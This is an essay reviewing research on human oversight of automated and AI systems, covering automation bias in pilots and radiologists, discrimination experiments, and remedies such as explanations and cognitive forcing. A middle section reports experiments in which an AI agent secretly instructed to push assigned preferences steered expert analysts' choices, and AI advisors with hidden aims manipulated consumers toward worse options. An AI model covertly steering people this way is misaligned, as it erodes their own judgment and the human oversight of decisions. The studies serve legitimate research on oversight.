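In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who, unlike Mackworth's observers, had automatic help. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

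After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Some of the constant routines had a low detection rate, so a steady system may make people complacent even if it isn't very good. Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't predict that, because a poor system gives people a good reason to check.

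In a second experiment, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This is hard to reconcile with Mackworth's results, though his watches lasted four times as long as these sessions. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. A caseworker who also answers the phone is therefore at risk, even if she has years of experience.

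### Missed events and wrong prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 on the two forms of automation bias. They called it an omission error when people missed an event that the automated aid did not announce, and a commission error when people followed a wrong prompt.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. The flights included 100 events in total, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong prompt six times. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always accurate.

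Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

On average, the students underrated the aid. They thought that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its prompts were right, when both figures were 94%. Students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. People can evidently know that a system makes mistakes and still not check the prompt in front of them, so the awareness that Article 14 calls for may change little.

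The students with the aid still scored better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka reports the totals and the figures for ordinary events, and the other figures follow from the error counts and totals.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
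| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, participants gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. An organisation can therefore be right to introduce a system that makes people less vigilant, but it shouldn't count on those people to catch the system's failures.

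Professional pilots made similar mistakes, according to Aviation Today (2000). On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Almost all the pilots still shut down the engine, though they answered in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

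Adding a second person may not help much. In a further experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, and found no significant difference between the two groups in either kind of error. The EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match is stricter than this set-up, because each person must confirm it separately. Skitka's pairs shared a task, and the co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve.

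### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical AI gives doctors an interpretation, such as a likely diagnosis, whereas older instruments gave them a measurement to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that hopes for such systems depend on the rarely examined assumption that the model's accuracy carries over to the clinician who uses it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists notice an AI system's errors. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

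Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to RSNA (2023), the society that published the study. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms after a correct suggestion and about 20% after a wrong one. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to about 46%, so even they got most mammograms wrong after a wrong suggestion.

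The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the study doesn't show how accurate they would have been without one. Good suggestions raised their accuracy, which explains part of the gap, and only the rest is harm from bad suggestions.

A smaller experiment found that experience gave people more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the result for the most experienced group could easily be partly luck.

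People can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. In another mammography study, the median reader's sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze less often and for less time in these cases. This suggests that they overlooked many of these cancers because they searched less, not because they saw something suspicious and deferred to the AI.

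Doctors can also recognize the right answer and not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases that the trainees put in the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A hospital that checked only the categories would miss these errors. As with the pilots and the fire alarm, better knowledge would probably not have helped, because the trainees had already categorized these cases correctly.

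### A heart-sound system that gets worse

An AI system can be accurate when a hospital buys it and deteriorate later, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the patients. In November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* a randomised experiment on whether doctors notice such a decline. Of the 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, only 11 were experienced doctors; 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 18 were final-year medical students.

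Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that nine were right in the first group of ten, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last group, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

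Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half worked under cognitive forcing, a design that makes reviewers think first. They heard the recording, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it before they saw the recommendation. They could then change their answer. Their first answers also show how well people did without the AI.

In the first block of ten, the AI was 90% accurate and the participants' final answers were 81% accurate, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. When an AI is 90% accurate, people break even if the share of its errors they catch is nine times the share of its right answers they reject. If the participants caught 58% of the errors in this block, as they did in the last one, they must also have rejected about 16% of the right answers, so their ratio was less than four.

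In the last block, the participants were 58% accurate. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, they must have given the AI's answer 42% of the time. In each of the last three blocks, their final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the answers people gave before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of those earlier answers did not fall significantly during the experiment. So the participants corrected many of the AI's errors, but they would have done better without it.

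After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Many people must therefore have rejected individual recommendations without concluding that the system was failing. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report a faulty system could go a long time without learning of the fault.

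Schlicker and colleagues expected cognitive forcing to help, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who had answered first were 52% accurate, and people who saw the AI first were 65% accurate. This difference is little more than one recording per person, and because scores varied widely within each group of 24, it is only about 1.7 standard errors. It could plausibly be due to chance, so it does not show that answering first is harmful. The experiment is still evidence against the assumption that reviewers will defend a correct answer once they have committed to it.

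The researchers tentatively suggest that participants came to doubt themselves more than the AI. In the group that answered first, participants' confidence fell even before they saw the recommendation, although their unaided accuracy did not fall. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the system. It's plausible that people who had read that the system was 96% accurate would blame themselves when they repeatedly disagreed with it.

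The paper proposes two possible standards for successful oversight. People and AI together should either do better than the AI alone, or do no worse than people alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first block and the second standard in the other three, so the combination never did better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

The experiment has several limits. The participants had no patient in front of them and little information beyond the sound. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so the effects of the AI's decline may be mixed up with those of fatigue or practice. Few real systems would go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A real fault may well be subtler and so harder to notice.

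### When people ignore good advice

People also reject recommendations they should accept. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues gave more than 225 radiologists the predictions of an AI system trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. The system alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, so most of them would have improved by following it. But on average the AI made no difference to their accuracy, as Moehring explained in an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*.

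The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI was confident, especially that a patient did not have a condition, its prediction made radiologists more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, they did worse than with no help. Moehring gave two reasons. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which the researchers call "AI neglect". They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

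The second mistake can make people overconfident. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, then sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. The odds are now 3 to 1, or 75%. If the AI's prediction reflects only the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 75%. If she counts the prediction as independent evidence of the same strength, she triples the odds again to 9 to 1, or 90%.

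In another experiment, Moehring and colleagues gave fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it put the probability at 95%. The main problem here was that people overestimated how good their own information was.

People sometimes adjust advice in the wrong places. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, written for the Oxford Business Law Blog, Sele and Chugunova summarise an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well other people had done in a maths test. They worked from short profiles and could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose estimates that were almost identical, so that only the source differed.

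The students' adjustments made the estimates less accurate. The students were also less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did, they tended to change it by less. An organisation that relies on reviewers to prevent the worst mistakes wants the opposite. The students may have lacked the information to do better, since a short profile gives little indication of when a prediction is badly wrong.

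The option to adjust did change how people felt about the algorithm. When students had to accept an estimate unchanged, 66% chose the algorithm over equally accurate people. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the estimate, and they were more confident in their predictions. This gives some support to Green's worry that oversight can legitimise a system without making it better, though the students were choosing a tool for themselves, not judging a government's use of one.

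The same reviewer can follow bad advice and ignore good advice, so the experiments showing these two errors don't contradict each other. Such a reviewer has a low *d* and a high *f*. If her employer tells her to trust the system less, she will probably reject more of its wrong answers and more of its right ones, which needn't make her better at telling them apart. For the same reason, her override rate, the share of recommendations she rejects or changes, doesn't show whether she reviews well.

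### What the experiments show together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, and found that on average the combination did worse. Combinations tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Results were also worse for tasks that involved making a decision than for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

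Their comparison is strict. If a doctor improves from 70% to 80% accuracy with the help of a system that is 90% accurate, the result counts as a loss because the system alone is more accurate, even though her patients are better off than before. This is the right comparison for an organisation that could let the system decide alone and wants to know whether to add a reviewer. If the law or the nature of the work requires a person to be involved, comparing with the person alone is more useful.

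The average also covers many different tasks and ways of presenting advice, so a benefits office can't use it to predict what its own caseworkers would add. The pattern fits the break-even condition. Schlicker and colleagues similarly found that participants did worse than a good AI and better than a poor one. But participants also did worse with a poor AI than without it, so a person using a weak system won't necessarily do better than both the system alone and the person alone.

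### Participants with nothing at stake

Many experiments on AI advice recruit people through online platforms that pay them for each task. These participants earn more by finishing quickly, and they face no consequences for accepting a wrong recommendation, such as a prediction about whether a stranger will reoffend. Their errors may therefore be due to how little they cared, which would make them a poor guide to how a professional would behave.

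Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Two tested people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, on tasks unlike their actual work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. These counts add up to ten rather than nine, so at least one must be wrong. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field.

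The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from about 13 studies that differed in other ways. Most of those that found the bias asked people to predict an uncertain future, and Ziadeh and Knoche think such tasks may themselves increase reliance on AI because they are harder. Counting studies for and against also ignores their size, and a small study can miss a bias that exists.

Professional experience seems to reduce automation bias without reliably removing it. In experiments where professionals did tasks close to their own jobs, pilots mistakenly shut down an engine, and very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. In the heart-sound experiment, neither work experience nor self-rated skill changed the results, though with 11 experienced doctors it could have detected only a large difference.

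Even professionals have less at stake in an experiment than at work. No passenger dies if a pilot in a simulator shuts down the wrong engine. The same pilot might check the other indicators on a real flight. Researchers can't put real passengers at risk to find out, so this part of the objection is difficult to test.

### From laboratory rates to a workplace

The share of errors that people miss depends heavily on how often the system fails. The 41% of unannounced events that Skitka's students missed and the 42% of wrong recommendations that the doctors accepted are therefore not reliable estimates of how many errors reviewers miss at work. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events, Dratsch's system was wrong on 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and the heart-sound system was wrong on half of all recordings, whereas a deployed system might be wrong in 1% of cases.

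Researchers use so many errors because showing each participant 20 errors at a rate of 1% would take 2,000 cases per person. But research on vigilance suggests that people detect a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A reviewer who has seen months of correct recommendations may also trust the system more than someone who started using it an hour ago. Reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of errors at work than in the laboratory.

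Other differences between the workplace and the laboratory could help people notice more errors at work. A doctor can examine the patient, and a caseworker may know something about a claimant that isn't in the file. They may also care more about a real person than about a recording. But they have less time, more interruptions and longer days than most participants. Nobody can use these influences to calculate a workplace detection rate from a laboratory one, or even be sure which is higher.

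Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the rates it measures. Skitka's two groups faced the same events and differed mainly in whether they had the aid, so it's reasonable to conclude that the aid made people miss more of the events it failed to flag. A caseworker's miss rate may be far from 41%, but her employer should still expect her to notice fewer problems on her own once the system starts flagging them.

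The experiments also undermine the assumption that people will notice an error if they have the information to do so. Skitka's students missed errors even though they had accurate gauges on the same screen, a warning that the aid could fail and flights of just over eight minutes. An employer whose reviewers work in less favourable conditions needs its own evidence that they catch errors. That evidence is harder to collect at work, where the right answer may not be known for years and some decisions have more than one defensible answer.

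## Experiments on judgement calls and unfair recommendations

Some decisions have no single right answer. Suppose a claimant for housing support spends four nights a week at her mother's flat, and a caseworker must decide whether she lives alone. Experienced caseworkers could reasonably disagree. If the AI system recommends "no" and the caseworker accepts, nobody can show that the caseworker missed an error. The shares *d* and *f* have no meaning here because there are no wrong answers to count.

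Researchers can still test whether people or the system determine the decisions by randomly choosing which answer the system recommends and checking whether people's decisions change with it. If caseworkers decide "lives alone" equally often whichever answer the system recommends, they are making the decision themselves. If their decisions follow the recommendation, they have formal authority but little real authority.

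### A data analysis steered by coin flips

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment on 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, which also ran the study. The researchers wanted to test the usual assumption, noted in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

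The client was a fictional farming cooperative with a subsidised advisory service for its members. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it, and needed it to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%. To estimate the effect, the analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports the share of analysts who sided with the agent on each decision in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*.

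| Decision | Options | Took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | By their change over time, or by their levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

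The board had not defined productivity, so the analyst had to choose a measure, and that choice could change the result. If the enrolled farms harvest 5% more per hectare but spend 4% more on fertiliser and labour, yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1%. The 5% rise in yield per hectare is enough for the board, but the 1% rise is not. An analyst could defend yield per hectare if they think the members are short of land, or yield per unit of cost if they think the members are short of money. More data on harvests wouldn't settle which measure is right, because the disagreement is about what the cooperative should want.

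For each analyst, a coin flip decided which measure the agent favoured. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat this preference as its own view, bring it up when the analysis reached that point and make the strongest honest case for it. The instructions forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position. Separate coin flips set its preferences on the other decisions.

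Across all four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option that was, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had had no influence. Analysts chose an option more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, by 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Provided that nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip determined the outcome of about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analysts would have made the same choice either way, and the agent happened to favour that choice half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

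KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

But analysts also gave up views they already held. In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. When the agent then disagreed, 60% switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. The reported difference was 53 percentage points (*p* < 0.001), which is very unlikely to be due to chance despite the small number of cases. 新智元 relays Tamkin's example of an analyst who studied the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote out a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code for it, then argued for changing two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted in one short sentence.

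### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

A fifth coin flip set whether the agent favoured extending the service or ending it. When the agent favoured extending it, 54% of the analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The researchers estimated the effect at 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069). If the agent's preference made no difference at this stage, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 7% of such experiments, just above the usual 5% threshold. By a rough calculation from the *p*-value, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one of about 35 points, so they don't show that the analysts judged independently of the agent here.

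Analysts also had less left to decide by this stage. Each earlier choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, but once an analyst had an estimate, she mainly had to compare it with the board's threshold. The four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the results they had planned to test, but it fits how the task worked.

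This is a problem for any organisation that asks a person to approve only the final result. A manager who checked an analyst's report for mistakes might find none, because every choice in it was defensible. The agent would have influenced the report through choices that the manager had no reason to question.

### What the analysts said about their decisions

After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent's views. Average confidence in the conclusions was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions and 73 among those who had departed from it at least once.

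The researchers also asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some of them almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The other 85% may not have forgotten where their arguments came from. They were asked for reasons, and "the agent suggested it" is a weak one. An analyst who found an argument convincing could honestly give it as her own. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions correctly. Still, their explanations would have badly misled anyone who used them to judge how much the agent had contributed. The ICO wants organisations to record what a reviewer did, and a reviewer's written reasons may not be enough for that.

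### How far the result applies elsewhere

The hidden instructions probably made the agent more persuasive than usual. It argued for one side and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. People who approve an agent's actions in daily use don't normally face one that has been secretly instructed to persuade them, so 86% is not an estimate of how often they follow an agent's recommendations.

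Even without assigned preferences, the agent wasn't neutral. It chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent would push most of its users the same way, whereas the coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions. If ten research teams use the same agent and reach the same conclusion, a reader may mistake this for ten independent confirmations. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

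The analysts also had little reason to resist the agent's influence. The client was fictional and the data synthetic. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the task as relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters to them or the agent's bias conflicts with their own. This is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because everyone did the same task. Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, though a study of 50 people could have detected only large differences.

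The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 of the 50 participants had begun. Registration is meant to prevent researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and it does so less well if some data may already exist. Choosing the analysis this way is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points, but the late registration is a stronger reason for caution about the borderline result on the final recommendation.

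### Whether following good advice is a failure

An analyst in this experiment could object that she did nothing wrong. The agent was honest, its argument was sound and the option it favoured was defensible. People often take good advice from colleagues without regarding it as a loss of control.

The agent also seems to have improved the analysts' work. Eleven further participants chose to work without AI. Six of their analyses (55%) had serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) done with the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. Because these participants chose to work without AI, they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. A cooperative that cared only about avoiding mistakes would probably want its analyst to use the agent.

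The objection is less convincing as a defence of the analyst's control. If the coin had landed the other way, most of the analysts would have accepted the opposite option, also because of an honest argument. The arguments may explain why they were satisfied with their choices, but not why they chose one option over the other. An analyst would have had to compare the arguments for both options to make the choice herself, but she usually heard the arguments for only one. Turner reasonably wants to be able to explain, before he signs an analysis, why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An analyst who can do that and still agrees with the agent has kept the final say.

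How much this matters depends on why the board hired the analyst. If it doesn't mind which measure of productivity she uses, it loses little when the agent picks one. But if it wanted her expert judgement about what to measure, it has received the agent's preference presented as hers.

The objection also assumes that people can tell honest advice from dishonest advice. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment that casts doubt on this, published in September 2026 by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. They asked 233 people to rate options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI advisor. Some advisors had a hidden aim of promoting an option designed to be worse, and some of these also used established influence techniques. Both kinds of misaligned advisor made the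 odds of people preferring a worse option about five to eight times as high. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called these advisors helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral advisor. The participants were choosing products rather than analysing data, but their impression that the advice was good was a poor guide to whose interests it served.

### Recommendations that discriminate

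Unfair recommendations are hard to catch for a related reason. If a man and a woman are equally qualified for a job, an employer can defend choosing either, so neither choice is an error by itself. The discrimination shows only over many decisions, for example if a system prefers the man in eight out of ten such pairs. A reviewer who sees one pair at a time may never notice it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act nevertheless relies on human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination.

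The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals provide that protection. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI. Some recommendations came from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system the researchers had programmed to be fair.

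Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals were equally likely to follow the discriminatory system and the fair one, taking the advice in 55% of cases. The professionals' review therefore did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but no less bias by nationality. The reduction in gender bias came from changing the system rather than from the reviewers' ability to recognise unfair advice.

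How much the professionals relied on the AI is less clear. An early account by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the centre's policy team, described them as having "largely ignored AI advice". That is compatible with the 55%, because people often agree with a recommendation they would have arrived at anyway. The professionals' choices also reflected their own preferences about as much with the AI as without it. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because if the professionals mostly ignored the AI, any discrimination in their decisions may have been largely their own.

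In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the AI. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the participants lacked fitting intentions, which more time per case or a better display would not have fixed.

People followed a biased system more closely in a University of Washington experiment, reported in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and only details such as names and student societies signalled their race. The participants' choices came to mirror the AI's bias. Because the qualified candidates were equally good, participants never had to accept a visibly worse one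 to follow the AI. As in the farming study, they may have followed the system because they had no strong preference of their own.

### Fair scores and unfair responses

Reviewers can also add bias that the recommendation does not contain. Ben Green, the critic of oversight policies, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen studied this with risk scores, which some American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked online workers to predict how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again if released. Their predictions were less accurate than the score's, even when they could see the score.

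People also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. A score higher than their own estimate tended to raise their predictions more for black defendants, and a lower one tended to reduce them more for white defendants. For example, people who would otherwise have rated two defendants with the same score at 30% might move the black defendant to 45% and the white defendant to 40%. A court that audited only the score would miss this difference, because it arises when people use the score.

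In a later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to make the decisions themselves. A judge deciding on release must weigh the risk of a new offence against the liberty of someone who has not been convicted. Data cannot settle how much risk is too much, so this too is a judgement call. Seeing a risk score made participants more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. When other participants decided on government loans, the score made them more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. The scores were meant only to improve people's predictions, but in both settings they also changed how much weight people gave to risk.

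Both studies tested members of the public, so the effects may differ in size for judges or loan officers, who have training and their own habits. The 1.9% change is also small, but a court could easily miss a change like this because each decision would still look like the judge's own.

### Recruiters who made a shortlist fairer

The most favourable result comes from a study of real recruitment, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system offered a recruiter a list of candidates to contact, which the recruiter could check or skip before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs by hand.

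Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by comparing the shares of qualified women and qualified men who were selected. Suppose 100 women and 200 men are qualified for a job, and the recruiter contacts 8 of the women and 20 of the men. The shares are 8% and 10%, so the ratio is 80%, which American employment guidelines use as a rough threshold for concern.

The AI's own lists were the least fair. Recruiters who skipped them and searched by hand produced fairer lists, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. The fairest lists came from recruiters who checked the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. In this case, human review removed some of the system's bias.

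The recruiters decided when to check the AI's list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. If they tended to check it for jobs in which men and women have similar backgrounds, the combination would look fairer even if it had no effect. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The study measures who received a message but not who got the job, which Jobindex doesn't know.

The benefit, if real, may depend on how Jobindex organises the work. Its database hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters can't easily favour men. Where reviewers can see these details, their own preferences may affect their choices. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which an AI system gave people gender-balanced lists to choose from. The lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences.

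The Jobindex recruiters also contacted about 23 people per vacancy, so they could correct a lopsided list by adding candidates, without deciding that any particular recommendation was unfair. A caseworker who can only approve or reject one claim at a time has no comparable way to correct a pattern of unfair recommendations.

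## Trials of ways to make human review work

An organisation whose reviewers miss too many errors can change what the reviewers see, which cases they get, whether they or the AI assess a case first, or how their job is organised. The evidence on these remedies ranges from 15-minute online experiments to a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

### Explaining the recommendation

Designers add explanations so that a reviewer can judge the system's reasons as well as its answer. If the benefits system recommends a refusal and highlights the payslip that put the claimant over the income limit, the caseworker may notice that the payslip belongs to someone else. Explanations should therefore help her reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, which would raise *d* but not *f*.

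*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this on online workers, who either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, and paid a bonus for each correct answer. All the workers who had help from the AI saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had counted most towards the recommendation.

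On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, a rare case in which people and AI together did better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, and explanations prepared by a human expert did no better than the AI's own.

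On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. They accepted more of its answers, right or wrong, so both *d* and *f* fell. This makes sense if an explanation works as an argument for the AI's answer. An explanation is more likely to help if it makes checking the answer quicker than working it out. The caseworker can check the name on a payslip in seconds, but a statement that "the income pattern suggests high risk" gives her nothing to check.

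The researchers also tried highlighting the best evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to keep reviewers from adopting the AI's answer before they have thought about the case. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared several versions of it with ordinary explanations. Online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient whose replacement would cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The analysis covered 199 people.

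| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but it did not significantly raise their overall accuracy. People also rejected more good advice. The averages imply that, after a correct suggestion, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with about 72% with an explanation. Even with cognitive forcing, they did much worse than people without AI in cases where the AI was wrong. They would have scored 75% by accepting every suggestion.

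Participants also found the system more complex with cognitive forcing. More generally, the people who trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so an employer who picks the interface reviewers like best may let more errors through. The test also favored cognitive forcing because participants spent only about 15 minutes on it. Reviewers who have to commit to an answer 80 times a day might start entering anything just to see the AI's suggestion. When Schlicker and colleagues tried cognitive forcing on 48 physicians and trainees, it did not improve their accuracy.

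### Hearing the case for both answers

People who know that a system is usually right may read everything it produces as support for its answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this undermines scalable oversight, which aims to let people check AI systems more capable than they are.

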